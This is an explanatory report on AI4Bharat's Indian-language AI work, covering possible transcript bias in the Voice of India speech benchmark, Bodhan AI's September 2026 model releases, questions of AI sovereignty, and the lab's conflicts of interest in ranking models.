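AI4Bharat researchers helped write a benchmark that ranks AI4Bharat's own model, IndicConformer. The overall result doesn't look self-serving, since IndicConformer lost to Sarvam Audio in 14 of 15 languages. But the reference transcripts may have favored IndicConformer in some languages. To save time, the team had software draft the transcripts, which people then corrected. Versions of OpenAI's Whisper model drafted the transcripts for 11 languages, and IndicConformer drafted those for the other four, Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. Those are the only languages in which IndicConformer came first or second. It ranked between fourth and eighth in the rest.

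Drafting could favour the model that produced the drafts, because a checker who has just read a plausible version of an unclear word may hear that version, and the "correct" transcript then repeats the model's guess. AI4Bharat's specifications bar translators from using machine drafts for test sentences for a similar reason. Mehendale, Mehndiratta and colleagues (2026) gave transcribers drafts from several recognisers to limit "bias from any single system" in *Indic DiarBench*, Sarvam AI and AI4Bharat's test of conversations with several speakers. The Voice of India paper reports no test of whether its drafts favoured IndicConformer, so this remains an inference.

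There are good reasons to doubt that using IndicConformer to draft the transcripts explains its lead in these languages. A native speaker checked every draft against the audio, and other people then checked the transcripts in six rounds. The lists of accepted spellings drew on the output of all the systems, so rivals didn't lose points for spelling words differently. The comparisons in Assamese, Maithili and Urdu didn't include two strong competitors, Amazon's system and Saarika 2.5, although IndicConformer beat both in Odia. The team may also have chosen IndicConformer for these drafts because it was already good at those languages.

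*SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the lab, offers limited evidence on this bias. It compared IISc's new recogniser with three others on eight public test sets. It and Voice of India both tested IndicConformer and Gemini 3 Flash, so the gap between those two systems can be compared across the studies. On Voice of India, IndicConformer's error rate was 47% lower than Gemini 3 Flash's in Assamese and 45% lower in Odia. On the IISc tests, it was only about 20% lower in each. Biased drafts would produce this pattern. But in Punjabi, where Whisper wrote the drafts, the gap was also wider on Voice of India (23%) than on the IISc tests (2%). The studies used different recordings and scoring, which could account for much of the difference. Some bias in Assamese and Odia seems likely, but its size is unknown. The best check would be for people to transcribe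 a sample from scratch and score the systems again.

The IISc results are also the best independent evidence that IndicConformer is a good model. Its error rate averaged 30.2% over 17 languages, against 33.9% for Sarvam's Saaras v3 and 39.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are strict scores, so spelling may account for part of the lead, and one of the eight test sets, Kathbath, was AI4Bharat's own. IISc's SraVaani did better, at 28.4%, but it was trained on VAANI recordings similar to some of the test material. Its training data also appears to include IndicVoices, so AI4Bharat's open data probably helped IISc achieve the lower error rate.

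In the newest comparison, published in September 2026, IndicConformer had the lowest average error rate on both field recordings and noisy internet audio. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, tested ten systems on 99 hours of speech in all 22 languages. Sarvam's two models, Saaras and Sarvam Audio, came close behind IndicConformer. Sarvam staff co-wrote the paper, and the lab made 43 of the 99 hours by the same method as IndicVoices, so those recordings resemble speech its model was trained on. The best systems had error rates of roughly 10–15% on the field recordings and 27–34% on the internet audio. None of these comparisons includes the recogniser that Bodhan AI released with the lab in September.

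Together, the tests support using IndicConformer as a free speech recogniser for the scheduled languages, especially the smaller ones. Sarvam Audio was clearly better for telephone conversations in the largest languages.

### Why most of the test set is closed

AI4Bharat releases nearly everything it makes, but it and Josh Talks released only part of Voice of India. Outsiders can download that part and ask for their systems to be run on the rest. Some of the data is held back because developers can train on a public test set, or adjust a model until it does well on that set and nowhere else. Bhogale and colleagues report that systems with good scores on FLEURS, a widely used public test, often did much worse on Voice of India. This is weaker evidence of such tuning than it seems, because FLEURS consists of people reading aloud, while Voice of India uses telephone conversation, which is harder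 for any recogniser.

Keeping test data secret is generally sensible, since a leaked test measures little. But it also prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the Assamese and Odia transcripts, which are the ones that raise doubts about bias. Vimarsha is open, so anyone can check its transcripts but can also train models on them.

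## What part does AI4Bharat play in India's effort to build its own AI?

The Indian government wants sovereign AI, meaning AI that the country can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. Its main programme for this is the IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024. According to Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages*, the Mission has shortlisted 12 teams to build foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for particular jobs. It also works to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power, backs 30 applications in fields such as farming and health, and offers models and data through AIKosh.

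It is less clear how much of a sovereign system has to be Indian. In the strict sense, a sovereign model is one that an Indian team trains from scratch in India. The Chariot-1 models meet that test. The top civil servant at the information technology ministry unveiled them on 26 November 2026, and Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026) reported that the developer, a company in the Mission, had pre-trained them from scratch in India. In a looser sense, "sovereign" covers any system that Indians control and host in India, even if it started as a foreign model.

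AI4Bharat supplies models and data to public services, people to a leading company, and tests to the whole field. This work is less visible than the Mission's flagship models, which AI4Bharat did not make. The four launched at the government's AI summit in February 2026 came from Sarvam AI, the government-funded group BharatGen, and the companies Gnani and Socket.

### Which public services use its models?

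In June 2025, Business Standard reported that AI4Bharat's models "now power key public digital platforms". It explicitly said that Bhashini and Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot for farmers, use the lab's models. It also mentioned SUVAS, which the Supreme Court uses to translate judgments, and voice payments on UPI, India's instant payment system, but did not identify the models behind them. The article, about Nandan Nilekani's second grant, quoted only Nilekani and the director of IIT Madras, and gave no usage figures for any of the four services.

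The evidence is strongest for Bhashini. The lab is its data unit, and AIKosh's *Indic-Conformer model for ASR* describes a Bhashini speech recogniser for north Indian languages that was trained on Shrutilipi, the lab's collection of radio news. The evidence for the farmers' chatbot is weaker. AI4Bharat has cited a "PM Kissan bot", apparently the same service, as an example of how language models can help people outside the educated elite, but it didn't quite say that the bot runs on the lab's models.

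Download counts don't reliably show how widely AI4Bharat's models are used. AIKosh has recorded 16 downloads of IndicTrans2 and 106 of the Bhashini recogniser, which would be very few for national infrastructure. But many developers get models from Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, where AI4Bharat counted more than 400,000 downloads of its first IndicBERT. A service that has already installed a model may also handle millions of requests without downloading it again.

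Reuse by companies is easier to confirm. AIKosh's *Krutrim Translate* describes a translation model from Ola Krutrim that extends IndicTrans2 to passages of 4,096 tokens and uses the lab's parallel corpus for training. Krutrim released the model under its own licence, which IndicTrans2's MIT licence allows.

The lab also advises on services that others build. EkStep Foundation's *The Partner Ecosystem* describes Listen At Scale, a programme in which automated voice agents asked people structured questions in local languages and recorded their answers. It tested an alternative to government phone and text messages, which people cannot reply to. Sarvam AI supplied the technology and AI4Bharat was the "knowledge partner".

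### Sarvam AI

AI4Bharat co-founder Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan, the Nilekani Centre's mentor, founded Sarvam AI in August 2023. The government later chose Sarvam to build a sovereign language model, which is the lab's most direct link to the flagship programme.

The two organisations still work together, though they also compete in speech recognition. In *Sarvam Translate*, Sarvam AI credits a partnership with AI4Bharat for its June 2025 document translation model, and the lab's newest document reader uses a Sarvam component.

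It seems reasonable to give AI4Bharat some credit for Sarvam's success, though nobody can measure how much. The lab gave Sarvam's founders several years of experience with Indian-language data before the government started paying for sovereign models. But a company also needs money, customers and computing power that a university lab can't supply.

### The models released with Bodhan AI

AI4Bharat is more directly involved in Bodhan AI, the education centre at IIT Madras. Khapra is principal investigator of both. Bodhan AI is a not-for-profit company, and Koul reported in Business Standard that it follows the example of UPI, a shared public system on which private firms build their own products. Bodhan AI plans an equivalent for education called the Bharat EduAI Stack.

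On 4 September 2026, Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat released five models for four tasks. The speech recogniser comes in two versions, Core for accuracy and Flex for a choice of scripts. They published the translation model as Indic-Translate, but Vishnukumar (2026), in *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*, called it Bodhan-Translate.

| Model | What it does | Languages | Foreign model it started from |
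|---|---|---|---|
| Indic-Transcribe Core | Speech to text | English and 24 Indian languages | Canary (Nvidia) |
| Indic-Transcribe Flex | Speech to text in native, Roman or mixed script | English and 26 Indian languages | Canary (Nvidia) |
| Indic-Translate | Translation to and from English | 22 Indian languages | Gemma 4 (Google) |
| IndicOCR | Page images to text | Print: English and 22 Indian languages; handwriting: English and 12 | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) and PP-DocLayoutV3 (Baidu) |
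| Indic-Speak | Text to speech | English and 22 Indian languages | Llama 3.2 (Meta) |

Press reports, including one in The Week, said that Bodhan AI had built the speech recogniser by further training Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 ASR. But Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core* and *Indic-Transcribe-flex* both name Canary, also an Nvidia model, as the base. The sizes fit Canary better too, since both versions have 1.2 billion parameters, while Nemotron 3.5 ASR has 600 million, according to BME TMIT's *Speech to Text*, a guide from a Hungarian university. The reports may refer to a third version, Indic-Transcribe-lite, which Bodhan AI recommends for live transcription. Nemotron is designed for live use, so it would be a natural base for that version.

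On the Voice of India telephone recordings, the Core recogniser had a lower error rate than Sarvam's Saaras V3 in all 15 languages. Bodhan AI reports averages of 8.7% for Core and 10.7% for Saaras, but the plain average of Saaras's scores for the individual languages is 10.1%, which reduces Core's lead from 2 points to 1.4. In Maithili, Core's error rate was 11.3%, whereas in April no system had an error rate below 24.7%.

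Sankrityayan's *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* (2026) reports that Bodhan AI trained the speech recognisers on 1.3 million hours of audio data that combined human transcripts, less reliable labels and synthetic speech. The recognisers process at most 30 seconds at a time and can't separate overlapping speakers. Users should also specify the language, because Flex identified Bhojpuri correctly only about 5% of the time when the language wasn't given.

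IndicOCR's results show more clearly where an Indian model is useful. *IndicOCR*, by the lab's partner Bodhan AI, reports that the model read 86.2% of printed words correctly, against 86.6% for Sarvam Vision and 80.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's average is low mainly because it got less than 1% of words right in Manipuri and Santali, whose scripts it probably can't read. IndicOCR scored 83.8% in Manipuri and 74.7% in Santali. Across the other 21 languages, Gemini was slightly ahead of IndicOCR, at 88.0% to 86.6%, and it was also better at handwriting. A Santali archive would therefore do better with one of the Indian models, though a school in Delhi might choose either Gemini or IndicOCR.

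The evidence for the other two models is weaker. Indic-Translate scored 59.0 on Bodhan AI's own test of whole documents, compared with 47.4 for Sarvam-Translate and 31.9 for IndicTrans2. The score measures overlap with a reference translation, and IndicTrans2 was at a disadvantage because the lab had trained it on single sentences. Bodhan AI had not finished its human evaluation when Sankrityayan wrote. Indic-Translate has to go through English to translate between two Indian languages.

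For Indic-Speak, Bodhan AI generated 30,000 readings of mixed-language sentences in ten languages, had a speech recogniser transcribe them, and had a language model rate how well the transcripts preserved the content. About 93% got the top rating. The rating measures whether the words are right, not how pleasant the voice sounds.

### How open are they?

The speech models and IndicOCR have a new licence that is stricter than the MIT licence on IndicTrans2 and IndicConformer. The new licence lets anyone download, change and use the models for free, including in commercial products, if they credit Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat. Anyone who passes on a modified version must keep the same licence. A company with 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement. The licence also bans uses such as mass surveillance, election manipulation, cloning people's voices without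 consent, and companion apps that simulate romance.

The condition most likely to affect Indian start-ups is that a company needs Bodhan AI's written permission to run the models as a service for other developers, unless it publishes an equally capable open version within 90 days. Non-profits, governments and universities are exempt. Bodhan AI sells such a service itself, at Rs 0.10 per minute of transcribed audio, so the rule also protects it from competitors. This is slightly at odds with Khapra's statement at the launch that Bodhan AI aims to "build with the ecosystem, not compete with it". Its prices are low, though, and Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026) reported that its educational applications would remain free for students, teachers and partner state governments.

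### Is a model sovereign if it started abroad?

All of the September models started from the work of American or Chinese companies, so they aren't "fully homegrown, from data to tech". Careers360 used that phrase in February 2026 for the "sovereign AI stack" planned by Bodhan AI, which the education ministry and IIT Madras had just launched.

The word fits other parts of the system better. Bodhan AI controls the new weights and offers access to them on infrastructure it describes as sovereign, which should let Indian institutions keep students' data under Indian rules. The training data is probably the most Indian part, because AI4Bharat spent years collecting it. The hardware and much of the software are foreign. Bodhan AI serves the models with Nvidia's software and measured IndicOCR's speed on an Nvidia chip.

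The practical reason to start from a foreign model is that its developer has already paid for the most expensive stage of training. AI4Bharat trained IndicBERT and its successor for writing text, IndicBART, from scratch. After Meta and the French company Mistral released large open models, the lab noted that the field's emphasis had shifted to adapting them. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* reports that Gemma already had some ability in several Indian languages, which shortened Sarvam's training. Google is promoting its own product, but the claim is plausible, and Sarvam's decision to use Gemma supports it.

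Adapting a model also leaves more money for covering small languages. Chariot-1's speech generator, which its developer trained from scratch, supports English and ten Indian languages, while Indic-Speak supports English and 22. This single comparison is only suggestive, since the two teams may have had different priorities. A foreign supplier also can't switch off a model that an Indian institution has already downloaded.

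But suppliers such as Google and Alibaba could stop publishing weights. If they did, Bodhan AI could keep its present models but would fall behind as closed systems improved. Foreign licences also continue to apply. The independent developer iniquitous, who adapted Indic-Speak as *indic-speak-mlx-bf16*, notes that both Meta's Llama licence and Bodhan AI's own licence cover the model. Indian developers also can't inspect most of the data used to train the base models, so they may inherit gaps and biases that they can only find by testing.

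A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, also tends to break Indian words into many small pieces if it was designed mainly for English. This makes a model slower and more expensive to run. Bodhan AI avoided this in IndicOCR by replacing Qwen's tokeniser with one from Sarvam. Chariot's developer went further and mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, much as AI4Bharat had rewritten most scripts in Devanagari for IndicTrans2. The developer reports that Indian text needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokeniser.

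Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the AI school at IIT Madras, said at the September launch that India had to go beyond adapting existing models. The five models being launched were themselves adapted, which made this an odd argument to make there, but it has some merit. Engineers learn to train large models mostly by doing it, and a country that only adapts other people's models won't have that skill if it suddenly needs it.

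Adapting a foreign model still looks like the better choice for reading documents, translation and speech. A school can test these narrow tasks directly, and the original model matters less once the developer has trained it heavily on Indian data. The case for starting from scratch is stronger for a general language model that will answer questions about history, religion or politics, because the choice of training data affects those answers in ways that are harder to detect. In either case, training in India would still depend on Nvidia's chips.

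### Can AI4Bharat judge other people's models?

AI4Bharat has set up two platforms to help governments and companies that buy AI find out which systems work in India, whoever made them.

In November 2025, the lab launched the Indic LLM-Arena, where users compare language models. A user types or speaks a question in any mixture of languages, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one (Khan, 2025, *Indic LLM-Arena*). Khan gives the example of a model that follows Western custom by suggesting a bottle of wine as a housewarming present, when sweets or an idol of Ganesha would suit many Indian homes.

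The Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength. If two systems have strengths a and b, the chance that the first wins a vote is a ÷ (a + b). A system of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three votes out of four. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two systems even if no user has compared them. Khan said the lab would publish a leaderboard when it had enough votes, and later release the anonymised data.

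This method suits questions of taste and natural language but is less suitable for testing safety, one of the Arena's three stated aims. Ordinary users rarely try to make a model spread rumours about a religious group, and someone asking for legal advice may prefer a confident but wrong answer.

Safety testing needs questions with known good and bad answers. The Voice of India platform, which AI4Bharat and Josh Talks launched on 4 August 2026, is supposed to cover safety as well as speech, language models, document reading, cultural fit and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff. The lab is also working on a set of tests called IndicLLMSuite, which in July 2026 it expected to release soon. *Marking benchmarks*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, raised the question of whether Western models would recognise common Indian frauds or suspicious requests about Aadhaar, the national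 identity number.

Most results so far seem to be about speech. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) describes the original benchmark, which divides its speakers into 139 regional clusters. Josh Talks' later *Benchmark Report*, on a single company's speech recogniser, found that the system sometimes misidentified the language of an entire utterance, which caused 52.3% of its word errors in Urdu. It also sometimes wrote English words in Russian, Chinese or Thai. These findings are useful to a buyer because an average error rate would hide them.

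Northeast Herald's *Expanding AI infrastructure in India* reported that Google would provide computing credits for the Arena while AI4Bharat ran it independently, and quoted Khapra on the need for a "neutral, standardized benchmark". Google announced the credits alongside new capacity for Indian customers to run its Gemini models, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Cloud & IIT Madras Launch Indic Arena*. Google is therefore helping to fund a ranking in which Gemini, which it wants to sell in India, would be an obvious entrant. Hiding the models' names from voters protects well against favouritism in the votes, but AI4Bharat still decides which models to include and which suspicious votes to discard.

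The lab's own models are a bigger problem than Google's money. Kaushal Bhogale, Khapra and colleagues wrote the Voice of India speech benchmark. Bodhan AI lists Bhogale, the first author, as a member on Hugging Face, and its recogniser now has the best published score on the benchmark. Even if nobody trained on the secret recordings, people who made the test know its conventions and difficult cases better than a rival can.

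The ranking of Gemini 3 Pro and IndicConformer also reversed between two published sets of scores. In April, Gemini had an average error rate of 16.4% on Voice of India and IndicConformer had 19.0%. In Bodhan AI's September comparison, the plain averages are 18.9% for Gemini and 16.6% for IndicConformer. Bodhan AI may have used a different part of the recordings, new settings or a revised list of accepted spellings, but it doesn't explain the change beside the scores, so a buyer can't tell from them which system is better.

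A lab like this still has good reasons to build tests. Few other groups have speakers, transcribers and researchers for so many Indian languages, and IISc, an obvious alternative, also builds recognisers. AI4Bharat can credibly compare Google's and Sarvam's systems, provided it publishes its methods and sponsors, but it can't judge IndicConformer or Indic-Transcribe independently.

This would matter more if India adopted a single official ranking. Speakers at a session on Bhashini agreed that India needs a nationally coordinated evaluation system, possibly with a single leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Democracy Leveraging the Bhashini Stack*. If AI4Bharat supplied the tests, another body should hold the secret test recordings and run the lab's models. The information technology ministry would be an awkward choice because it pays for many of the models it would rank.
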